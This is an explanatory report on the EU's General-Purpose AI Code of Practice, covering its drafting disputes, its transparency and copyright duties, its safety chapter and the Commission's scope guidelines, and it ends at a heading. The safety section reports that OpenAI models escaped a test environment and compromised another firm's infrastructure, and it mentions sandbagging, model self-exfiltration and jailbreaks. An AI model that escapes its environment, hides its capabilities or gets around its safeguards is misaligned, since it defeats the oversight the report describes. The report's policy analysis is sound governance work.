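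A separate complaint concerned the consultants the Commission had hired to help the AI Office run the process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, Wavestone had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024; Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works with several model providers; and CEPS's paying members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. The consultants organised meetings and, according to people involved, reviewed or summarised written comments for the drafters.

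Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The Commission did not answer the campaigners' questions before they published. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that in June 2025 the campaigners took the matter to the European Ombudswoman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

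### Pressure from companies and the US government

The companies' main argument on substance was that the Code went beyond the Act. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper, and Google and Microsoft made much the same argument to member states. The drafts did contain some things the Act does not mention, such as six-monthly reviews. But the Code was meant to add detail, so this objection is weak on its own. A better test is whether a measure helps to meet a duty in the Act.

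The argument suited the politics of early 2025. At a summit in Paris in February, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could "kill" AI. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission in April to object to the Code. The Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and pressed for a pause in implementing the Act.

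Providers also had leverage because signing was voluntary. Meta announced in February 2025, before the text was final, that it would not sign. Nemitz and Oueslati argue in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that some EU officials had come to judge the Code's success by how many large companies signed it, which let those companies demand changes in return for signing. One civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that the Code would be "a joke" without those companies' signatures.

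Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati thought the Commission had more leverage than it was using. The Act would still bind companies that refused to sign the Code, and the Commission could give the Code general validity without anyone's signature. This is legally correct, but in spring 2025 the Commission was reluctant to enter another dispute with Washington, and the companies presumably knew it.

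### The missed deadline and the final text

The AI Office missed the deadline of 2 May 2025. In a statement that STM quotes, it cited a need to "prioritise extended feedback cycles as requested by all stakeholders". By 2 May, participants had sent their last written comments, and the chairs were working on the final version in private.

At the end of June, Nemitz and Oueslati wrote that leading US companies had been meeting the Commission bilaterally and had exclusive access to the latest text. In July, five members of Parliament complained that most providers had reportedly received the full final draft while Parliament was not consulted. According to Andrews, in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the five included Brando Benifei, who had helped to negotiate the Act, and Axel Voss. The group alleged that the Commission had allowed last-minute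 cuts to public transparency and weaker provisions on assessing and mitigating risk.

The drafts support part of the complaint about transparency. Under the first draft, companies would have published their safety frameworks and reports, with redactions where necessary. Under the final Code, they need to publish only summaries, and only where publication is needed to assess or mitigate systemic risk. Participants without access to the late text had no chance to argue against this substantial cut.

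Benifei nevertheless credited Parliament with securing important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright, and said that providers had won enough concessions to have "no excuse" for not upholding the Code. The technology industry association CCIA Europe also criticised the Code, calling it overly prescriptive. It accepted that the safety chapter had become simpler, but said that the provisions on copyright complaints and opt-outs had got worse.

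Meanwhile, technology companies and businesses that use their products had been pressing the Commission to delay enforcement of the Act, and the chief executives of leading European companies joined them in early July. The Commission refused, and the duties began on 2 August as planned. Providers had 23 days to read the final Code and decide whether to sign, instead of the three months intended under the Act.

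## What the transparency and copyright chapters require

Two of the Code's three chapters, on transparency and copyright, apply to every provider of a general-purpose model, whether or not the model poses systemic risk. In the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency chapter has three measures and a form to fill in, and the copyright chapter has five measures. A provider can meet the transparency chapter mostly with facts it already has. The copyright chapter is harder to meet because it depends on unsettled points of copyright law and web technology.

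An imaginary company with 150 employees illustrates what the chapters mean in practice. It has trained a language model with 30 billion parameters (weights) on 8 trillion tokens (fragments of text). It collected some of the text with its own web crawler, a program that gathers pages automatically, and bought some as a dataset. Training took about 1.4 × 10^24 operations, well below the threshold for systemic risk. The company sells online access to the model and keeps the weights private.

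### The Model Documentation Form

By the time the company puts its model on the EU market, it must have documented all the information listed in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*, though it may use its own format. The form has eight groups of questions, and each answer has its own recipients.

| Group | Main contents | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
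|---|---|---|---|---|
| General information | Names, release dates, any earlier model it builds on | All | All | All except proof of authenticity |
| Model properties | Architecture, design, inputs and outputs, size | Exact size | Size as a range | Size as a range, no design rationale |
| Distribution and licence | Access routes, licence, extras such as code | Link to the licence | Link to the licence | Type of licence |
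| Use | Acceptable use policy, intended uses | Yes | Yes | Yes, plus technical requirements |
| Training process | Main steps and reasons for design choices | Yes | Yes | No |
| Data | Sources, amount, cleaning, checks for illegal content and bias | Yes | Yes, with a rounder figure for the amount | Type, origin and cleaning only |
| Compute | Training time and number of operations | Detailed figures | Rough figures | No |
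| Energy | Energy for training, computation needed to run the model | Yes | Yes | No |

Companies that build on the model automatically receive their part of the documentation. Regulators receive only the particular items that the AI Office requests, either for itself or for national authorities. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. If the request covered training compute, the AI Office would receive the figure of 1.4 × 10^24 operations, while a national authority would receive only the order of magnitude.

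The recommended lengths of the written answers add up to about 3,000 words. Bruegel, an economics think tank in Brussels, says this chapter is easy to comply with because frontier models can now fill in the form. That seems right for the descriptions, but some of the figures may be harder to get. For example, a company that rents its computers may not know how much energy training used. In that case it can enter "N/A" and state what information it lacks.

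The form has no field for test results or known weaknesses, so a customer that wants to know, for example, how well the model handles Portuguese contracts has to ask the provider. The provider must answer within 14 days, barring exceptional circumstances, but only if the customer needs the information to understand the model's relevant capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act. The provider can also protect its trade secrets.

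The European Commission's *Transparency Chapter* keeps the Act's exemption for open-source models without systemic risk. If the imaginary company's model qualified, the company could skip the form but would still need a copyright policy. A company that becomes a provider by modifying someone else's model has to document only the modification.

### The five copyright measures

EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material. It lets anyone copy works for this purpose if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. The copyright chapter assumes that training an AI model can fall under this exception.

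The EU's Court of Justice has not yet ruled on that assumption. Its first case on generative AI and copyright concerns news articles that Google's Gemini chatbot presumably used in its answers, according to Kluwer Copyright Blog's *First Reflections on AG Szpunar’s Opinion in Like Company* (2026). *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) advised the Court that the questions about training were hypothetical, because nothing suggested that Google had trained Gemini on those articles. Szpunar analysed those questions anyway and found that training involves copying protected works but does not conflict with their normal exploitation or unreasonably harm rightsholders, which supports the chapter's assumption. But the Court does not have to follow the opinion, and it may not answer the questions if it agrees that they are hypothetical.

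Measure 1.1 requires signatories to set out their copyright policy in a single document and assign responsibilities for it within the company. The Code encourages but does not require them to publish a summary of the policy.

Under Measure 1.2, on lawful access, crawlers must not get around paywalls or other technical barriers. They must also skip websites that courts or public authorities in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) have recognised as persistent commercial-scale infringers. An EU web page is meant to link to the official lists, so companies do not have to judge websites themselves. However, this part of the measure does not cover a pirate library until a court or authority has acted against it.

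Measure 1.3 covers machine-readable opt-outs. The company's crawler must obey robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that crawlers should not visit. The company must also follow other suitable protocols if a standards body has adopted them, or they are state of the art, widely used by rightsholders and "generally agreed" in discussions at EU level. It must publish details of its crawlers and how it handles opt-outs, and let rightsholders receive automatic notice of changes.

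The dataset that the company bought falls largely outside these commitments. The drafters cut the third draft's provision on such datasets after criticism from all sides, according to COMMUNIA's *Our thoughts on the final version of the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025). Copyright law still applies to the dataset. The provider is also asked to explain in the documentation form how it obtained the rights to such data, unless its public training-data summary, which the Act requires separately, already does so.

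Measure 1.4 requires the company to use "appropriate and proportionate" safeguards against outputs that reproduce protected training content in an infringing way, and to ban infringing uses in its terms of use. Open-source licences cannot restrict use, so providers who use them must instead warn users about infringement in their documentation. The measure applies even when another company builds the product that uses the model. Earlier drafts targeted similarity to existing works and then "memorisation", but the chair had doubts about "memorisation" because it has no legal definition. The final wording fits the law better but gives engineers little idea of how much safeguarding is enough.

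Measure 1.5 requires the company to name a contact for rightsholders and accept electronic complaints that it has broken its commitments under the chapter. It must handle these complaints diligently and within a reasonable time, but there is no fixed deadline. It may disregard complaints that are manifestly unfounded or that repeat one it has already answered for the same rightsholder.

For the imaginary company, the two chapters together lead to a fairly short list of tasks:

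- write the model documentation, the copyright policy and terms of use that ban infringement;
- publish contact details for the AI Office, customers and rightsholders, instructions for complaints, and the information about its crawler;
- give customers their part of the documentation;
- update the documentation as the model changes, and keep old versions until ten years after the model went on the market.

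The copyright chapter sets no comparable period for keeping old policies. Measures that it requires to be "proportionate" should take account of small companies' interests, but obeying robots.txt is not one of those measures.

### Too weak, or beyond the Act

Forty organisations of authors, performers, publishers and producers signed the *Joint statement by a broad coalition of rightsholders* (2025), which the recording industry association IFPI published three weeks after the Code. They called the Code and the Commission's accompanying documents "a missed opportunity" and accused the Commission of largely ignoring the people the Act's copyright provisions were meant to help.

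The statement does not criticise any particular measure, but the reliance on robots.txt is a likely target. Only a website's owner can edit the file, so photographers whose pictures appear on a newspaper's site cannot use it to opt out, and neither can musicians on streaming platforms. COMMUNIA, which campaigns for users' rights and often disagrees with rightsholders, joined them in objecting to this reliance during the drafting. It thinks the final text is better because signatories now commit fully to following other suitable protocols, whereas earlier drafts asked only for best efforts.

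COMMUNIA also regretted the loss of public disclosure. A provider can keep its whole copyright policy private, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the provider follows it. But COMMUNIA overstated the loss when it wrote that the final Code had dropped all disclosure commitments, since Measure 1.3 requires providers to publish information about their crawlers.

A fair reply to the rightsholders is that a code under the AI Act cannot rewrite copyright law. The European Commission's copyright chapter states that following it does not amount to compliance with copyright law, so rightsholders can still sue a signatory. But they first need evidence that the company used their work, and the chapter gives them little help in getting it.

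Developers argued that the copyright chapter went beyond the Act. CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) objected to its provisions on complaints, opt-outs and search engines. xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an over-reach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). Google signed the whole Code but worried about "departures from EU copyright law".

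The objection about search engines is weak. Publishers fear that opting out of training could reduce their traffic from search, and the Code only encourages companies with search engines to prevent this. The complaints mechanism is a better example of the Code going beyond the Act, since Article 53 does not mention one. But the Act does require providers to have a policy for identifying and respecting opt-outs, and complaints are an easy way to find out where that policy fails.

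CCIA Europe also said that signatories were at a disadvantage to companies that stayed out. The European Commission (2026) told Parliament in July 2026 that the AI Office supervises compliance with Article 53 whether or not a provider has signed. A company that refuses the chapter therefore avoids its specific commitments but still needs a copyright policy.

### The search for opt-outs beyond robots.txt

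How much Measure 1.3 adds to robots.txt depends largely on which other protocols count as generally agreed. The Commission consulted on seven candidates in the winter of 2025–26. It plans to publish a list of agreed protocols and review it at least every two years. According to the performers' organisation AEPO-ARTIS, signatories would then automatically have to comply with the listed protocols.

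*AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We* (2026), by CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, reports strong disagreement in the consultation. The Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* (2026), a post on CCIA's blog, says that a first workshop on 2 June 2026 did not resolve the disagreement and that the Commission delayed the second. The post also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops.

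Much of the argument is about whether an opt-out should be attached to a website or to the work itself. CEPIC (2026) wants the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, which is stored inside an image file and has been used by photographers and news agencies for more than 20 years. This would help photographers whose pictures appear on other people's sites. The Disruptive Competition Project replies that anyone can alter metadata, that platforms routinely strip it when they compress files, and that it does not prove who owns the copyright. *Technical TDM Opt Out Solutions*, by the German digital industry association Bitkom, concludes that none of the seven candidates is mature or widely used enough to become a standard.

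The industry groups have an interest in a short list, but their point about stripped metadata is serious. A register of opt-outs might avoid the problem by recognising works from digital fingerprints calculated from their content. In July 2026 the Commission was finishing a feasibility study of such a register. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026), from the non-profit behind the Creative Commons licences, also proposed an EU register in October. It complained that there was still no agreed standard and that crawlers did not respect even robots.txt.

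On 17 July 2026 the AI Office reviewed Measure 1.3 with the Signatory Taskforce, the group in which signatories discuss how to apply the Code, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026). Providers should publish information about their crawlers, how these follow robots.txt, and any other ways they respect opt-outs. This is very close to the Code's wording, so the meeting seems to have been more of a reminder than a clarification. CADE's account of the copyright discussion does not mention infringing outputs or complaints.

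The most practical progress came from the companies. In late October 2026, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI said they would support a new opt-out by 2027. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that a website's owner could add a few lines to robots.txt to refuse AI training by every crawler, instead of constantly updating a list of crawlers to block. An Anthropic employee wrote the proposal and submitted it to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), the standards body responsible for robots.txt.

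The IETF has not adopted the proposal, so the Code probably does not yet oblige signatories to follow it. The proposal could still become the usual method because four large companies support it. But it covers only training, so a news publisher that objects to chatbots using its latest articles in their answers would need a different signal. The IETF's working group is still arguing about how to define one.

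## What the safety and security chapter requires

The Code's third chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. The experts who drafted it assumed it would apply to about five to 15 companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter*. Before releasing a model, each company must decide whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it has set in advance, and explain its decision to the AI Office. The chapter is fairly exact about the steps and deadlines, but it lets each company decide how much risk is too much.

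### Ten commitments, one process

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments, roughly in the order a company would carry them out.

| Commitment | What the signatory does |
|---|---|
| 1. Safety and Security Framework | Describes how it assesses and limits systemic risk across its models |
| 2. Risk identification | Lists the model's systemic risks and how each could cause harm |
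| 3. Risk analysis | Tests the model, estimates each risk and monitors the model after release |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to go ahead |
| 5. Safety mitigations | Adds safeguards against misuse and harmful behaviour |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protects the model against theft and unauthorised access |
| 7. Model Report | Gives the AI Office its evidence and its reasons for going ahead |
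| 8. Responsibility | Assigns people and resources to manage the risks |
| 9. Serious incidents | Tracks and reports serious harm linked to the model |
| 10. Documentation | Keeps records and, where necessary, publishes summaries |

Commitments 2 to 6 form a loop. If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safeguards and goes back to identifying risks. It must complete the whole process before it puts a model on the market. If something seriously undermines its conclusions, it must repeat the process, though it can reuse any parts that still hold. During development, it runs lighter tests at points it chooses, such as after a certain amount of training.

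The Framework covers all of a company's models, while a Model Report usually covers one. In the Framework, a company defines risk tiers, which are levels of dangerous capability, and describes in general terms the safeguards it would need at each. The company must also disclose whether governments or other outsiders have a say in its release decisions. Signatories of the Seoul commitments had already promised to publish something similar to the Framework.

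The Framework must also include a forecast, for each risk with tiers, of when the company will have a model that exceeds the highest tier its existing models have reached. The company can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and it must explain its assumptions.

Companies may draw on joint forecasts with other providers. The Signatory Taskforce discussed this at its third meeting in 2026, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. One idea was to combine the companies' estimates into a regularly updated industry-wide forecast. This would help the AI Office notice a company whose forecast is far from the rest. It would be less useful for detecting errors that all the companies share, which seem likely when they build similar models.

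### The risks to assess

Every signatory must assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse, where a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials easier or more damaging;
- loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence, where a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting vulnerabilities automatically;
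- harmful manipulation, where a model helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers.

A company must also look for other systemic risks, starting from the five areas in the Act's definition, such as public health and fundamental rights. It must consider examples such as major accidents, loss of privacy, discrimination, damage to democratic processes and concentration of power. Such a risk must also meet the rest of the definition, so it has to be specific to the most advanced capabilities.

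This second step gives companies a lot of freedom. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) notes that the descriptions of the four specified risks barely mention fundamental rights, except under manipulation. A company could conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model and would then only have to describe in its Model Report how it had looked for such risks.

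For each risk, the company writes scenarios of how the harm might happen. This is probably hardest for manipulation, because advertising and politics also involve persuasion and the harm may consist of many small effects. The Taskforce discussed how to define realistic scenarios involving chatbots, other applications or widely distributed AI-generated content, so that companies could test their models under similar conditions. It seems to have left the details open, since CADE expected further work on the methods.

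### Testing, and when outsiders must take part

To analyse a risk, a company gathers information from sources such as research and past incidents, tests the model, works out how the model could lead to harm, and estimates the probability and severity of that harm. The estimate can be a number or a word such as "moderate".

The tests must be at least state of the art, and the testers must try hard to bring out what the model can do. In a cyber test, the testers should be as skilled as the attackers in the company's scenarios. They must also reduce the chance that the model hides its abilities, known as sandbagging. Where appropriate, they should test the version with the fewest safeguards, because a refusal to write malicious code shows little about whether the model could write it. The chapter suggests allowing at least 20 business days for most kinds of test.

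Qualified outside evaluators with no financial or management ties to the company must also test the model, unless the company searches for them early and finds none. One way to search is a public call open for 20 business days. If the company finds no evaluators, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk.

Outside testing is also unnecessary if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model that the company knows well. The new model must not score higher on quick benchmarks of general and dangerous capabilities, except for small increases that do not materially raise the risk. The company must also see no materially different way for the new model to cause harm and have no other reason to think it riskier.

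The reference model has often gone through the Code's full process. But a model released before the Code's publication can also be used if there are no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable, so some reference models may never have been assessed under the Code. This probably matters little for flagship models, which normally outscore their predecessors. The exception is more useful for smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model.

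After release, companies must give an adequate number of outside evaluators free access to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules on security and disclosure, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. Models similar to safe ones are exempt here too.

### Deciding whether to go ahead

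For the four specified risks, a company must define measurable tiers based on what a model can do, with at least one tier above the model's current level. For other risks, it can use different criteria if tiers do not suit them. Either way, the company chooses the criteria and must justify them in its Framework.

The company then compares the test results with the criteria and adds a safety margin. The margin allows for tests that missed something, improvements to the model after testing, and safeguards that someone may get around. The company can proceed only if it finds the risks acceptable, both individually and overall. If it does not, or foresees that they will soon become unacceptable, it must first take measures such as restricting the model, adding safeguards or withdrawing it from the market. The same rule applies to developing the model and using it inside the company.

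### Safeguards and security

A company's safety measures must withstand deliberate attacks, such as jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model ignore its rules) and fine-tuning that removes its safeguards. The chapter suggests, but does not require, cleaning the training data, filtering the model's inputs and outputs, and giving access only to vetted users.

The security commitment requires each company to set a Security Goal, which states the attackers it intends to keep out. The goal must cover insiders, including AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. It must also cover outside groups of about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and who already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks. The company needs to include a hostile government's hackers only if it expects them to attack.

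An appendix lists the measures for meeting the goal. They include encryption of the model's weights, a register of every stored copy, background checks on staff with access, and isolated environments that make it harder for a model to escape. A company may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective.

A model is exempt from the whole security commitment if it is less capable than a model whose weights anyone can download. Stealing it would presumably give attackers little they can't already get.

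### Who is responsible inside the company

Commitment 8 requires a company to assign responsibility for overseeing risk management, managing the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that it is adequate. The company must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. It must also promote a "healthy risk culture", which it might show through anonymous surveys in which employees say they feel able to raise concerns.

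The chapter describes one division of labour that normally counts as sufficient. A board committee oversees risk management, while senior executives such as the head of research manage the risks. Another executive with no responsibility for research or products, perhaps a chief risk officer, monitors their work. The head of internal audit tells the board whether the risk management is adequate.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, concentrates on the four responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification. It interprets the wording in light of its purpose and the surrounding law, and compares it with good practice in other safety-critical industries. It also gives companies a detailed checklist and advice on what to do first. These are recommendations, so they add no new commitments.

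### Model Reports and serious incidents

The Model Report explains in detail why the company considers the risks acceptable and what could make that reasoning fail. It contains the results of all relevant evaluations, with at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs from each, so the AI Office can see how the model behaved as well as how it scored. The company must also describe its safeguards and their limits, attach any available reports by outside evaluators, and outline how it plans to develop the model over the next six months. The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

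For serious incidents, the deadline for the first report depends on the kind of harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or the theft or escape of model weights | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of EU duties that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

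The time to report starts when the company becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident, though exceptional circumstances can justify a delay. Indirect involvement counts, and so does involvement that the company has good reason to suspect but has not proved. For example, according to *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026), OpenAI told the AI Office about an incident in July 2026 in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of another company's infrastructure.

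The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, which model was involved and what the company is doing about it. A root cause analysis can come later.

### A model near a cyber tier

Suppose a company is training its first model with systemic risk and plans to release it on 13 September 2027. On 3 May it notifies the Commission, as the Act requires, that training will take more than 10^25 operations.

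The company's Framework defines cyber tiers using ten simulated business networks. A model reaches tier 1 if it can break into one of them with an expert's help, and tier 2 if it can break into three by itself. The company's earlier models are at tier 1, and the company forecasts that it will have a model above tier 1 between January and June 2028.

The new model outscores the earlier ones on cyber benchmarks, so the company cannot use the exception for similar models. In June the company publicly calls for outside evaluators and finds a qualified firm, which tests the model from 12 July to 6 August. In the company's own tests, the model breaks into one network by itself. When the outside firm gives it better tools, the model breaks into two networks.

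The model has not reached tier 2. But the difference between the two results shows how much they depend on the tools, and a determined attacker might find even better ones. The company therefore decides that its safety margin requires tier 2 safeguards. It monitors the model's use for signs of attacks and reserves the strongest cyber capabilities for vetted security firms. It then has testers try to get around these safeguards, repeats the risk assessment and finds the risk acceptable. It also brings forward the forecast in its Framework.

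The model goes on sale as planned. On 5 November the company learns that criminals used the model to break into a hospital group's systems and steal patient records. This is a serious cybersecurity breach, so the company has five days to report it. If the attack had irreversibly disrupted the hospitals' work, the deadline would probably have been two days.

| Document | Rule | Date |
|---|---|---|
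| Framework | Final within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before release | 31 May 2027 |
| Copy of the Framework for the AI Office | Within five business days of internal approval | 7 June 2027, if approved on 31 May |
| Model Report | By the time of release | 13 September 2027 |
| First incident report | Within five days for this type of incident | 10 November 2027 |
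| Follow-up incident report | At least every four weeks until the company resolves the incident | 8 December 2027 |
| Final incident report | Within 60 days of resolving the incident, here on 20 December | 18 February 2028 |
| Updated Model Report | Within a reasonable time after the incident, and at least every six months for the company's most capable models | 13 March 2028 at the latest |
| Review of the Framework | At least every 12 months after release | 13 September 2028 at the latest |

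The company could send the Model Report up to 15 business days late, by 4 October, if the AI Office considered it to be acting in good faith and it sent an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The revised forecast would have to reach the AI Office within five business days of approval.

The company could skip the six-monthly update if the model had not changed or a more capable one were due within a month, but the incident calls for an update anyway. The company must keep its documentation of the model for at least ten years after release and its incident records for at least five.

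### Where companies use their own judgement

In this example, the company chose the ten networks, the threshold of three and the size of the safety margin. A competitor could use easier networks, set the threshold at six and also call the result "tier 2". Both companies might comply with the Code, but the AI Office would learn little by comparing their tiers.

Much depends on the word "appropriate", which the chapter applies to the tiers, the safety margin and most safeguards. The glossary defines it as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Best practice means what the providers of these models accept as working best. Providers therefore help to set the standard for their own conduct, although Samwald and colleagues expect that providers will often have to meet the state of the art,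 which is a higher standard.

The chapter's recitals give several reasons for this flexibility. The Act requires measures to be proportionate to the risk. The best ways to make advanced models safe are still uncertain, and a company that finds an equally safe but more efficient method should be able to use it. The recitals also call for interpreting the commitments according to their purpose, because AI changes so quickly. This is a good reason not to fix a pass mark for cyber tests, which could soon be out of date, but a weaker reason not to require a common format for reporting the results.

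Providers' evaluations of biological risk are hard to compare because their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ, according to *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, an October 2026 report by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance. Evaluations also focus on the ordinary public version of a model and less consistently cover "trusted access" programmes, which may give selected users a version with a different risk profile. The AI Office has little insight into how companies respond to worrying findings before or after release.

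GovAI makes nine recommendations. One priority is to create a standard format for reporting how much a model helps someone do dangerous biological work. Another is to link each capability threshold to a named response, which would go further than the general description of safeguards the Code requires. Companies could adopt much of this under the current text, but some recommendations need new guidance from the AI Office or a revised Code.

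Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that better science would not remove every difference, because some choices are about values. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, for example, it counted refusals as successes, reasoning that a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. This errs on the side of overstating what the model can do. She considers the choice defensible but objects that OpenAI's account does not present it as a choice rather than a technical necessity. She wants the AI Office to publish a list of the points at which companies make such choices, so that each company would have to explain what it chose.

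The Code already covers part of this by requiring signatories to record their key decisions on systemic risk and their reasons for relying on a particular method, and to show these records to the AI Office on request. But the AI Office has to know what to ask for, and the public does not see the answers. A standard list of questions would help the AI Office, and it would also help the public if the companies' answers were published.

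CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* explains that some frameworks contain "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a company might change its approach to safety if competitors release capable but potentially unsafe models. The rule on when to proceed has no exception for competition. However, because companies write their own criteria, one could argue that its model adds little to the danger a rival has already created. The security exemption for models less capable than downloadable ones seems to follow similar logic.

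At the Taskforce's July 2026 meeting, the AI Office told signatories to use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. CADE does not report a definition of either term, so companies still have considerable discretion to decide when a rival's release counts as exceptional.

The drafters did not expect the text to settle such questions alone. In their statement, they asked the Commission to review the chapter regularly, for example every two years, and the AI Office to issue guidance in between. They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 people. Judging whether a company's safety margin is wide enough takes more expertise than checking that the company has one.

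## The Commission's guidelines and the training-data summary

The Code explains how a provider can meet its duties, but not which companies count as providers or which models count as general-purpose AI models. The European Commission addressed these questions in its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), published on 18 July 2025, eight days after the Code. The Code also leaves out the public summary of training content that Article 53 requires. The Commission published a template for that summary on 24 July, nine days before the duties began.

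The guidelines are not legally binding. According to the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, they reflect how the Commission interprets the Act and will guide enforcement. The template, by contrast, is compulsory for every provider, including companies that refused to sign the Code and those that release open-source models.

### Which models count

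The Act defines a general-purpose model by the range of tasks it can perform, which is hard to measure. The guidelines add a test that a company can apply without measuring that range. According to SCL's *European Commission issues guidance for general-purpose AI models under the AI Act* (2025), a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language (as text or audio) or turn text into images or video.

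The compute test is only indicative. The trade publication PYMNTS reported that a model that just transcribes speech or reads text aloud does not count as general-purpose, even if its training used enough compute, because its uses are too narrow. The guidelines also include eight reference models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Their training took between 7.5 × 10^22 and 6.5 × 10^23 operations, so the threshold falls among fairly small models.

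A common way to estimate training compute is to multiply the number of parameters by the number of training tokens and by six. The six is the number of operations per parameter for each token: two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter. The table applies this method to three hypothetical models, all trained on 15 trillion tokens.

| Parameters | Training compute | Status | A company that modifies the model becomes a provider above |
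|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 9 × 10^22 | Just below the indicative threshold | – |
| 70 billion | 6.3 × 10^24 | General-purpose, not presumed to pose systemic risk | 2.1 × 10^24 |
| 400 billion | 3.6 × 10^25 | General-purpose, presumed to pose systemic risk | 1.2 × 10^25 |

With this amount of data, a model passes 10^25 operations at about 111 billion parameters. Its provider must then notify the Commission. The Act, as adopted in 2024, allows two weeks from the day the model crosses the threshold or the provider learns that it will. A large training run takes months and its developer plans the compute in advance, so the notification should normally arrive well before the model is finished.

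The Act allows for the presumption to be wrong in either direction. Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on GPAI providers* explains that a provider can argue that its model poses no systemic risk because of its particular characteristics. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold if its capabilities match those of the most advanced models. The law-firm blog Technology's Legal Edge notes that this standard is deliberately broad, which gives the Commission a lot of discretion. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, and it can change the criteria through secondary legislation.

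It had made no visible change to the guidelines by late April 2026, when its web page still presented the July 2025 version.

### Modified, open-source and imported models

Many European companies adapt existing models instead of training their own. A Commission spokesperson said that companies that make only small modifications should not be "unduly burdened", according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. Under the guidelines, a company generally becomes the provider of a new model only if its modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original.

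A company would have to train the 70-billion-parameter model in the table on more than 5 trillion additional tokens to exceed the limit. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far fewer. Fine-tuning the model on 10 billion tokens of legal documents, for example, would take about 4.2 × 10^21 operations, one five-hundredth of the limit. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) points out that the rule applies only to companies that modify someone else's model. However much further training the original provider does, the result still counts as the same model.

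The rule is generous to small firms, but it has two weaknesses. A company may not know how much compute was used to train the original model, since large developers usually keep this secret. Compute is also a poor measure of how much a modification matters for safety. Someone could remove an open model's safeguards using a tiny fraction of its original training compute and would not normally become a provider. The Commission could still treat such a change as significant, because it decides case by case and the one-third threshold is only a presumption.

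The guidelines clarify when providers of open-source models can use the Act's exemption from the two documentation duties. Among other things, the licence must let others use, modify and share the model freely.

The guidelines also cover models that reach the EU inside another company's product. Suppose an American developer supplies a model to a German software company, which builds it into an accounting program and sells the program in the EU. The American developer has the duties for the model, and the German company has any duties for the program. The developer can avoid the model duties only by explicitly excluding the EU market, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The German company would then presumably have those duties. A developer that builds its own model into its own product has both sets of duties.

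### Whether compute still tracks capability

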